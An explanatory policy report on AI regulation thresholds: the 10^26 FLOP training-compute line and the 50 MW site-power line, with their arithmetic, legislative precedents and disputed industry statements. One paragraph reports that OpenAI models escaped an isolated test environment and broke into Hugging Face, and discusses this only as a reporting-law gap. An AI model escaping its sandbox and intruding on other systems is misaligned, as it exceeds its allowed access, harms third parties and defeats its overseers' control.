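# Reporting and evaluation obligations for AI training clusters above 10^26 FLOP or 50 MW

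## Training compute, clusters and electrical power

Compute thresholds in AI regulation trigger legal duties when the computation used to train a model, or the computing equipment at a site, exceeds a set amount. Governments began writing them into policy in 2023, reasoning that the most capable models come from the largest training runs, which require a great deal of specialised equipment. Under one version, duties to report to the government and to test models for dangerous capabilities would start when a company trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or when a site full of AI chips can draw more than 50 megawatts (MW) of electricity. Many of the problems in drafting such a rule arise because the first threshold applies to a training run and the second to a site.

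### Training and inference

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training sets these parameters. A computer exposes the model to a large amount of data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model learns from the data (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). The first stage, pre-training, is long and uses broad data. Developers then improve the model with post-training, which includes fine-tuning on narrower tasks and learning from human ratings of the model's answers.

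Running a finished model is called inference. A single answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, and separate copies of the model can produce answers in separate buildings. But according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, the total computation a popular system uses for inference can exceed that used for its training by several orders of magnitude. Training and inference both need many chips and a lot of electricity, so a large AI site is not necessarily a training site.

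### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures how fast a chip or a group of chips can work. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. By the same analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed. The two abbreviations are easy to confuse, and a statute that mixed them up would regulate the wrong quantity.

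In Heim and Koessler's worked example, an Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020 with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that pace, 10,000 A100s would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations. The next generation, the H100, has a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and 10,000 of them running at that speed would need 117 days.

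Real training runs never reach that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data or for one another, and some break down. Utilisation is the share of the maximum speed that a run achieves. At 40% utilisation, the 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days, and a developer who wanted to finish in a little over three months would need 30,000 of them. Low utilisation makes a run take longer but does not affect the 10^26 FLOP threshold, which counts the operations performed.

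There is no agreed standard for which operations count towards training compute. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the main pre-training run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They wrote in 2024, before developers began using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on a large scale. The European Union's AI Act also counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data.

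### What makes a cluster

A cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to share one training run. In conventional pre-training, as Parshall (2026) explains in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, the machines process a batch of data, calculate how the model should change, and all update to the same new version before continuing. They exchange these updates so often that developers want them in one building, on very fast links. Thirty thousand chips scattered over a thousand offices therefore could not ordinarily train a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability.

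*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise treats high-bandwidth connections as essential to frontier training with current techniques. This is why legal definitions of a cluster tend to include a network speed as well as a computing speed. But researchers have developed methods in which separate groups of chips each train a copy of the model and share updates only occasionally, which makes a training run less tied to a single building.

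A cluster also differs from a site, because one site can hold several clusters, or a cluster and a great deal of unrelated equipment.

### Electrical power

Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and removing that heat takes additional electricity. The power supply therefore limits how many chips a building can run. For this reason, the industry now states a data centre's size in megawatts at peak load rather than floor area or number of servers, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* (2026).

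The figure depends heavily on where one measures. Parshall works it through for the H100:

- The chip alone has a rating of 700 watts.
- A server with eight such chips also powers processors, memory and fans, and its rating comes to about 1,280 watts per chip.
- Real jobs run at roughly 80% of that rating, or about 1,000 watts per chip.
- Cooling adds between 30% and 110%. With Parshall's middle value of 60%, the electricity meter outside shows about 1,600 watts per chip.

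IT power is what the computing equipment draws, the second or third line of that list. Facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling and losses. A site with 50 MW at the meter has about 31 MW for computing if cooling and losses add 60% to the IT power, and about 38 MW if they add 30%. Parshall had in mind small groups of chips under ordinary air conditioning, and large purpose-built data centres generally waste less. Even so, a rule that specified only "50 megawatts" would leave unclear which sites it covered, and whether it meant the maximum a site could draw or the amount it did draw.

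Megawatts measure the rate of energy use, just as FLOP/s measures the rate of computation. In the Congressional Research Service's example, a data centre that draws 100 MW for a full day uses 2,400 megawatt-hours of energy, about what 80,000 American households use in that time. Converting between the 10^26 FLOP threshold, which is a total, and the 50 MW threshold, which is a rate, requires assumptions about how efficient the chips are, how well the training run uses them and how long it lasts.

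### A run and a site

A developer knows the exact size of a training run only when it ends. It can estimate the size beforehand from the planned model and data, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* rightly lists as one advantage of using compute as a legal measure. But the estimate can be wrong, because developers abandon runs that disappoint and extend runs that go well. A duty that took effect at the 10^26th operation would apply only once the model was largely trained, which is late for a government that wants to know about it early.

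The usual remedy is to require companies to report training runs they plan to conduct. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, proposed that companies notify it every quarter if they were conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. This would give BIS advance warning, but it relies on companies to forecast their plans accurately and report them honestly.

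By contrast, a regulator can learn a site's power capacity before any chips arrive, because engineers fix it before construction and a utility has to agree to supply any site that will use the public grid. But capacity doesn't show how the site will be used. A 60 MW site may be used only to answer users' questions, or to train hundreds of small models and never a large one. A site below 50 MW can also exceed the compute threshold. Parshall estimates that some 20,000 H100s drawing 32 MW could complete a run of 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold, if they worked without a break for two years. Each threshold thus catches cases that the other misses, so it matters that meeting either one is enough to trigger the obligations.

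### Four companies, or one

A single training run can involve up to four parties. The site owner holds the land, the building and the grid connection. The operator runs the cluster and may rent computing time to a cloud customer. The developer trains the model. The cloud customer is often the developer, and the largest technology companies may fill all four roles themselves, but a rule must also work when the roles are split among different firms.

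The distinction between site owner, operator and developer matters because each knows different things. The site owner knows the site's electrical power. The operator knows how many chips there are, how they are connected, who rented them and for how long. Only the developer knows for certain what the training run is meant to produce and whether other clusters are contributing to it. A duty that begins at 10^26 operations therefore falls most naturally on the developer, while one that begins at 50 MW falls most naturally on the operator or the site owner.

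*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that operators, which it calls compute providers, can report on themselves and also keep records and verify customers' identities, as banks do under money-laundering law. In the paper's assessment, the billing and technical data that operators mostly hold already would probably be enough to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to measure how much computation a customer has used. Operators would need access to the customer's code and data to learn what it trained on or whether it had carried out a particular safety test. The paper also counts companies that supply computing only to themselves as compute providers, so a developer with its own data centre could not exempt itself by calling its use internal.

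### Why regulate through hardware

AI chips are easier to track than datasets or algorithms, which a developer can copy in minutes with little trace. An inspector can count chips, and a cluster of tens of thousands needs a building, a network, a cooling plant and a supply of power. A few companies, most prominently Nvidia, design the leading chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, so a government that wants to trace them can start with a small number of companies.

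The expense also limits how many companies can train frontier models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimated that only a few could, each making one or two such training runs a year. A rule that applies only above a large amount of computation can therefore exempt universities, small firms and most of the industry. Outsiders can also roughly check a claim about computation against chips and electricity use, but they have no comparable quantity to measure when checking a claim that a model is harmless.

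Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but call training compute "a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm. A small model built for a hazardous purpose could pose considerable risk, while some models trained with enormous compute may pose little. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations each year. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using the threshold as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Evaluation (structured testing of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold) then informs the decision about what else, if anything, the developer must do.

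That division of labour limits what a government can sensibly attach to the threshold. If reporting and testing requirements apply to a harmless model, the developer loses some time, but a ban on the same model would stop useful work for no reason.

### Where the two numbers come from

The 10^26 figure entered US policy on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development of AI. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, but drafters had already copied the figure and continued to do so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) records that the order also set a hardware threshold, based on computing capacity and network speed rather than megawatts. It covered clusters with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. The two thresholds are reasonably consistent. A cluster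 at the hardware threshold, about 100,000 H100s, would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds (11.6 days) at its theoretical peak speed, or in about a month at 40% utilisation.

BIS kept the same structure in its 2024 proposal, with one trigger for a training run and another for possessing a large cluster. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues also used this structure in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Congress did not enact.

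Thresholds in megawatts come from a different set of bills. The *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in June 2026, defines an AI data centre partly as a site whose rated maximum power or actual peak load exceeds 50 MW. It would have operators report energy use, water use and pollution to the Environmental Protection Agency. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction until Congress passes other laws, combines a 20 MW threshold with signs of dense AI hardware, such as liquid cooling, and also covers any site used for AI at scale. The Congressional Research Service notes a third bill with a 100 MW threshold and suggests that the thresholds differ because it is hard to tell an AI data centre from a traditional one by its power demand.

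| Text | Line for a model or run | Line for hardware or a site |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26 operations | 10^20 operations per second, links above 100 Gbit/s |
| BIS proposed rule (2024) | 10^26 operations | Large cluster, links above 300 Gbit/s |
| Romney bill (2024) | 10^26 operations, plus conditions on the model's abilities and availability | 10^20 operations per second, including links above 100 Gbit/s |
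| Sanders bill (March 2026) | None | 20 MW with dense AI hardware, or any use for AI at scale |
| Markey bill (June 2026) | None | 50 MW |

No known law or bill combines a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of 50 MW. The Center for AI Policy (2025), a research group in Washington, published a model bill that covers both developers and data centres, but its summary bases the exemption for developers on training spending, with a threshold of $1 billion, and gives no power figure. Proposals for international agreements do not combine the two thresholds either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them; the four that give numerical thresholds use total operations, operations per second or, in one case, a count of 16 H100 chips.

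The compute and power thresholds need separate justifications because their precedents had different purposes. To support the 10^26 FLOP threshold, a drafter can cite a series of earlier texts concerned with dangerous capabilities. The precedent for 50 MW is a bill about pollution, water and electricity, whose sponsors did not choose that threshold to identify sites capable of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

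## Why set a compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP

A drafter who adopts the 10^26 FLOP threshold has to justify both using training compute as the measure and setting the threshold at this amount. The arguments for using training compute remain fairly strong. The main argument for 10^26 FLOP was based on the models that existed in 2023 and is now dated.

### Why regulators measure training compute

Developers have made models more capable largely by making them bigger and training them on more data, both of which take more operations. Researchers have fitted curves, called scaling laws, to the results of many training runs. The curves relate training compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls fairly smoothly as compute rises, so a developer can roughly predict the loss of a large run from smaller runs.

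A government cares about loss only because models with lower loss tend to have greater abilities. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Heim and Koessler connect ability to risk in two ways. Many abilities, such as automated hacking, have harmful uses as well as good ones. People also use a more capable model more widely and depend on it more, so its failures do more damage.

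These are tendencies, and they hold best among general-purpose models. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, one-thousandth of its general threshold.

Compute is a practical measure for a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training a model. Capability tests require a trained model, and a developer can't count a model's users before release. Heim and Koessler therefore reject both measures as first filters, although they accept that capability tests track risk better than compute does.

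A compute threshold is also awkward to evade. With a given algorithm, a company that trains with fewer operations to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model, which is less of a concern. This argument depends on the algorithm staying the same, but algorithms have improved a great deal since 2023.

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP exempts small developers without having to define them, because they cannot afford training runs that large. They will remain exempt only as long as computation stays expensive.

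### How large a run of 10^26 is

One multiplication gives a good estimate of pre-training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, typically a little shorter than a word. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

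A model with 500 billion parameters reaches 10^26 operations after training on about 33 trillion tokens: 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26. Other combinations of parameters and tokens give the same total.

| Parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 167 trillion | 1,670 |
| 500 billion | 33 trillion | 67 |
| 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 17 |
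| 2 trillion | 8 trillion | 4 |

Few developers would choose the first or last row, because they would have to train a fairly small model on a vast amount of text or a huge model on too little. The formula matches Meta's published figure for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. That model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

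Many large models use a mixture of experts, which passes each token through only some of the model's parameters, and the formula counts only those active parameters. A model with 4 trillion parameters that uses an eighth of them for each token therefore counts as a model with 500 billion. Compute for reinforcement learning must be counted separately, because the model writes many attempts at a problem before it learns from them, and writing each token also requires operations.

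An Nvidia H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 396 trillion operations per second, so a single chip would take about 70 million hours (8,000 years) to perform 10^26 operations.

Rental prices vary with contract length and market conditions, and each additional dollar in the hourly price adds about $70 million to the cost of the run. At an illustrative $2 an hour, the run costs $140 million, and at $3, $210 million. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, paired 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million, which works out at about $1.40 an hour. These figures exclude salaries, failed runs and the experiments that come before a large run, so they understate the cost of becoming a developer at this scale.

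A training run of 10^25 operations takes a tenth of the chip-hours of a 10^26 run, or 7 million. At $2 per chip-hour it costs $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

### Why the number made sense in 2023

At the time of the executive order, in October 2023, every publicly known model had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Google's Gemini Ultra, all announced that year, among the models known to have used more than 10^25 FLOP. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

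Training compute for leading models was then growing about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler. At that rate, a fivefold increase takes about 14 months. A threshold at 10^26 FLOP therefore applied to no existing model but would cover most models built to surpass GPT-4 by scale. This is a sensible starting point for a new reporting scheme because the agency begins with no backlog and only a handful of companies to deal with.

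The order's figure was also provisional, meant to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition. The department never finished that definition, and later drafters copied the interim figure into permanent laws.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is the most important of them and took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, and most of its duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. In October 2025, outside analysts thought that only a few models exceeded the threshold.

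Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, so the total would roughly double every year. Epoch AI concluded that a regulator with a fixed threshold would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. In 2026, the worry that strong models may not reach 10^26 FLOP at all has become at least as pressing.

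### What outsiders can know about current models

Developers mostly keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so public lists of models above a threshold rely largely on estimates. Epoch AI compiled its list for 10^25 FLOP by going through recent releases from companies known to have enough hardware, such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. To find large models from less prominent developers, it checked common tests and leaderboards for scores at least as high as those of the weakest models known to have used more than 10^25 FLOP.

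Using benchmark scores to infer training compute is a reasonable way to find candidates but a poor way to check whether compute still tracks capability, because it assumes that a model with high scores probably used a lot of compute. An unusually efficient model would appear to have used more compute than it did until someone obtained better information about it.

Estimates for individual models suggest that some exceed the threshold. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The public evidence for 2026 consists mainly of two statements about training compute, which appear to differ by a factor of at least ten.

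### The McCandlish and Sacks statements

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people outside the company generally overestimate what it takes to train Claude. The Chinese news site Phoenix reported his statement the next day (凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some with far fewer. He attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. He also said that publishing this would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, but that the matter was important enough to justify it.

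Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do and so has more models between the two thresholds.

In October, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the 10^25 figure in a post on X that began "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of the post. A draft bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress, and Sacks thought that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On 30 November, he said that 10^25 was about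 one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

| | Sam McCandlish | David Sacks |
|---|---|---|
| Models described | Most Claude models released in 2026 | Leading frontier models in general |
| Training compute | Below 10^26, sometimes far below | Roughly 10^27 |
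| What the count includes | Pre-training and post-training | Unspecified |
| View of 10^25 as a threshold | In favour, for large developers | Against, as a burden on smaller firms |

Sacks's and McCandlish's figures are both lower than the old trend implied. If compute had kept growing fourfold a year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest runs would have reached about 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Sacks's figure of 10^27 implies growth of about 2.8-fold a year, and McCandlish's implies much slower growth for the models it covers.

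### How far the two can be reconciled

The statements describe different sets of models, which probably explains most of the gap. "Most" of Anthropic's releases leaves room for exceptions, which may well include its strongest models. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion of the news, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that McCandlish's wording is consistent with more than 10^26 operations for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably for Opus 5.5 too. Nesov guesses that the models below 10^26 include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. His working assumption for Fable 5.0 is 3 × 10^26. If that is about right, the gap to Sacks's figure shrinks from a factor of ten or more to about three.

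Companies also differ in how much compute they use for training. McCandlish was describing only Anthropic and has no access to other developers' training data. If Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 operations in 2025, a rival's largest model could plausibly have reached 10^27 in 2026 while a more efficient company stayed well below it.

Differences in counting could explain some of the remaining gap, but the most obvious candidate, reinforcement learning, doesn't seem to. It has become a large part of training, and backslashN reports that McCandlish clarified on X that his figure includes it. If Sacks's number covers only pre-training, including reinforcement learning in both figures would widen the gap.

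The number format a chip uses is a more likely source of error. Chips can do arithmetic on 16-bit numbers or on less precise 8-bit ones. Older AI chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, and according to Nesov, Nvidia's Rubin generation does it 4.4 times as fast. Anyone estimating a run's compute from the number of chips and the length of training has to guess which format the developer used. Guessing 8-bit when the developer used 16-bit doubles the estimate on older chips and more than quadruples it on Rubin. Ignoring utilisation inflates the estimate by another factor of 2.5 if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens avoids both errors, but developers keep the parameter and token counts secret.

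Nesov's own estimates show how much such guesses can change. He had put the early Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, which corresponds to 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens in all. After McCandlish's statement, he lowered his guess to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens, and also assumed 16-bit arithmetic. The formula then gives about 7 × 10^25. One disclosure thus moved an informed observer's best estimate from three times the threshold to below it. This gives regulators a good argument for compulsory reports, since nobody can reliably tell from outside whether a particular model is covered.

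It can also be unclear where one model's training ends and another's begins. Nesov thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic both sometimes continue pre-training existing models instead of starting afresh, and that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. Counting the inherited computation could make such a model's total several times larger.

McCandlish's evidence is better than Sacks's because McCandlish can see his own company's records. Sacks gave no method for his figure of 10^27, which is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Both statements are compatible with the view that the largest models from leading developers probably exceed 10^26. A duty at that level would therefore reach several of those developers, but it would miss many of the highly capable models that at least one of them sells.

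One of McCandlish's arguments for a lower threshold, that reliance on 10^26 had kept the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, is weak. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's position that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, but "threshold" there may not refer to compute. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two other reasons: developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. On that account, lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would not have made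 the incident reportable, but better definitions of an incident would have.

### The objection that the number is arbitrary

Models do not change abruptly when their training compute passes 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler acknowledge great uncertainty about how much risk goes with any given amount of compute. A lower threshold will miss fewer dangerous models but cover more harmless ones, and nobody can calculate the point at which these two errors balance.

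Any threshold on a continuous scale is partly arbitrary. The law accepts this in speed limits and tax bands because people need to know in advance which rules apply to them. This justifies having some number, but it gives weaker support for 10^26 in particular. One reason to set the number low is that the government loses its early warning when a model goes unreported, which matters more than the staff time lost on an unnecessary report.

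Drafters also don't have to choose a power of ten. With compute growing fourfold a year, the step from 10^25 to 10^26 represents about 20 months of progress, a long time in this industry. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would be just as easy to state and calculate. The main reason to prefer 10^26 is that companies already calculate against it for California, and a different number would give them a second set of borderline cases.

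### The objection from better algorithms

The same number of training operations produces a more capable model every year. Suppose better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three a year, about the gain that Nesov attributes to the new techniques of 2026. A model that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023 would then need about 4 × 10^24 in October 2026, less than half the lower threshold that Anthropic proposes.

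Defenders of the threshold can answer that leading developers have the same techniques and apply them to their largest runs. New abilities should therefore appear first in models well above the threshold. By the time a smaller developer can reproduce them with less compute, the government will have had time to study them and prepare. Heim and Koessler also expect the relationship between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would leave time to adjust the threshold.

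This answer was good in 2024, but McCandlish's disclosure has weakened it, because he says that models below 10^26 FLOP have pushed the frontier forward. He also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs grow little. If that happens, a gradual drift could accelerate.

How serious this is depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require, and commenters on LessWrong disagreed about that. The disclosure seemed to backslashN like very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because it suggested that small, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to produce these abilities. Nesov replied that the most worrying abilities may still need large runs. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and new methods cut that by a factor of three, an equally capable model would now take about 10^26. That would put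 it right at the threshold, and any further improvement would take it below.

Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that a focus on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security" (quoted by KQED). The warning applies to any compute threshold that officials treat as a measure of danger, but less so to one they use only to decide what to examine first.

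Better algorithms can be a reason to raise the threshold as well as to lower it. Heim and Koessler observe that better algorithms, like cheaper chips, bring more small developers above a given threshold, which makes oversight more expensive and spreads the burden to firms less able to bear it. If experience showed that models just above the threshold were harmless, that would also be a reason to raise it.

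### Capability that the count may miss

Post-training can improve a model substantially while using relatively few operations. Heim and Koessler cite research in which such improvements were equivalent to a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, although fine-tuning at the time added very little to the total operation count. On those figures, a model pre-trained with between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 operations could perform like a model trained with 10^26 operations but without those improvements.

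A partial reply is that every serious developer uses these techniques, so they improve models across the field, and the largest remain near the top. A law can also include post-training compute in its total, as SB 53 does, but this only partly solves the problem. Heim and Koessler opposed a combined total because scaling laws describe the effect of pre-training compute alone, so adding the two mixes operations that improve a model by different amounts. Kaplan notes that pre-training loss cannot solve the problem either, because it does not reflect the reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

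In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student acquires some of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. If one company trains both models, the threshold is still useful, because the teacher will have triggered a report and the regulator will know that capable students may follow. If the student's developer collected the outputs of another developer's model, it may not have to report. The counting rules determine whether the teacher's operations are included in the student's total, which could decide whether many of the models sold in 2026 are covered.

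A threshold on training compute also leaves out computation at inference, even though models answer hard questions better when they can reason at length first. A model with 500 billion active parameters uses about 2 × (5 × 10^11) operations for each token it writes, so a million tokens of reasoning on one problem takes about 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of 10^26. Users could have the model reason a thousand times longer without changing its training total.

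Changing the training threshold cannot account for the ability a model gains from extra reasoning, because that gain depends on how much compute users use after training. A regulator can ensure that any test of a reported model allows it a generous amount of reasoning, so that the result reflects what a determined user could obtain. The training compute count still identifies the models worth testing this way, provided that the underlying model's training exceeded the threshold.

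### Lower thresholds and smaller firms

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, American bills often use a high training threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, would ban training above 10^24 operations and monitor it from 10^22, because the treaty is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence.

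The arithmetic supports Sacks's complaint about a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Renting $14 million of computing could be enough for a run of that size, so price alone does not keep start-ups out of scope the way it does at 10^26. Sacks also argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of reporting and testing more easily than their smaller competitors.

Anthropic's published proposal largely meets this objection by adding a test of company size. Quartz reported in June 2026 that the proposed duties would apply only to models above 10^25 FLOP from companies with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research and development spending. A start-up that spent $14 million on a single run would normally fall far short of both dollar thresholds. Sacks predicted that the later draft bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, and fixed dollar amounts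 do catch more firms as an industry grows. But a firm with half a billion dollars in AI revenue can afford to file a report. The complaint is stronger when applied to the heavier duties in Anthropic's framework, such as hiring an independent evaluator and maintaining a robust security programme.

The choice of threshold therefore depends on whether the rule also has a company-size test. If it does, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover the capable models that McCandlish described while placing little burden on small developers. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is easier to defend if there is no such test, though it would miss many of those models.

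## Why add a power threshold of 50 MW

A government that relies only on a compute threshold has to trust developers to forecast the size of their training runs, which most developers treat as a trade secret. A power threshold gives the government a second source of information, because a site's electricity supply indicates whether the site could carry out a very large run, often long before one starts. A three-month run on H100s at a 50 MW site uses close to 10^26 FLOP. The two thresholds match less closely for newer chips, and many sites that draw 50 MW never train a frontier model.

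### What power records show before training starts

Anyone who wants to draw 50 MW from the public grid has to apply for it, and the utility or grid operator then studies whether its lines can carry the load. In November 2026, PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, proposed to study requests from large users and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). Under that plan, PJM would know about a new site roughly a year before the site could connect.

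Applications also give a rough idea of what a site is for. Utility Dive reported that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was tracking more than 438 gigawatts (GW) of requests from large users in June 2026, nearly 90% of it from data centres. That is enough power for almost 9,000 sites of 50 MW, so most of the requested projects will probably never be built. Some companies request power in several places and build in only one.

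By August the Texas queue had reached 474 GW. Governor Greg Abbott paused new data-centre connections while the state audited the queue (DiGangi, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, 2026). Applicants that failed to disclose their ownership and finances could lose access to the grid (Patel, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, 2026). An AI agency that demanded a report with every application would have the same trouble telling real projects from speculative ones. A signed connection agreement or the start of construction would be a better trigger, because by then the company has committed substantial money.

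Some of the biggest sites may never apply for a grid connection. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that the largest proposals are AI campuses of several gigawatts that would generate their own electricity off the grid. A rule that counted only grid power would miss them, so the 50 MW threshold should include power from every source. Such campuses still leave evidence, such as permits, cooling plants and construction work. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate the power of individual sites, often from the size of the cooling equipment.

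A site this large is hard to hide. 50 MW would supply about 42,000 American homes, at Parshall's average of 1.2 kW per household. Parshall considers any computing site above about 10 MW easy to detect by satellite, and calculates that 20,000 H100s and their cooling would need at least 5,000 square metres. But Epoch AI warns that data centres below 100 MW are harder to find. Both can be right, because a satellite may photograph a building long before anyone works out what is inside. A compulsory declaration would save the government much of that work, though it would still need ways to find undeclared sites.

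A power figure also reveals nothing about a model's design or training data, or whether the model exists. If a site is connected to the grid, its utility already has the figure because it needs it to plan the supply and bill the site.

When the duties begin depends on whether the rule measures a site's maximum capacity or its actual demand. PJM's transmission companies told federal regulators that many data centres draw far less power when they open than after they expand. A threshold based on actual demand could therefore take effect a year or more after the first chips start running, while one based on maximum capacity would apply from the start. Under Sanders's bill in the U.S. Senate, a site is covered if either measure reaches the threshold, so an operator cannot choose the lower one.

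### Converting 50 MW into a training run

The conversion takes three steps. With H100s and facility power, the arithmetic is as follows:

1. Divide the site's power by the power per chip: 50,000 kW ÷ 1.6 kW ≈ 31,000 chips.
2. Multiply by each chip's top speed and by utilisation: 31,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second.
3. Divide the compute threshold by that speed: 10^26 ÷ (1.2 × 10^19) ≈ 8.1 million seconds, or about 94 days.

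If the 50 MW refers to IT power, the site can power more chips. At a server rating of 1.28 kW per H100, it could run about 39,000 of them, which would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 75 days. The choice between the two definitions changes the time needed by almost three weeks.

Two of the assumptions behind Parshall's 1.6 kW would change for a large site. A regulator interested in capacity would use the servers' full power rating instead of 80% of it. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power at companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 times elsewhere. These assumptions give 1.5 to 1.8 kW per H100 and a run of 90 to 105 days. Parshall's figure is therefore also reasonable for large sites, partly because the two changes roughly cancel out.

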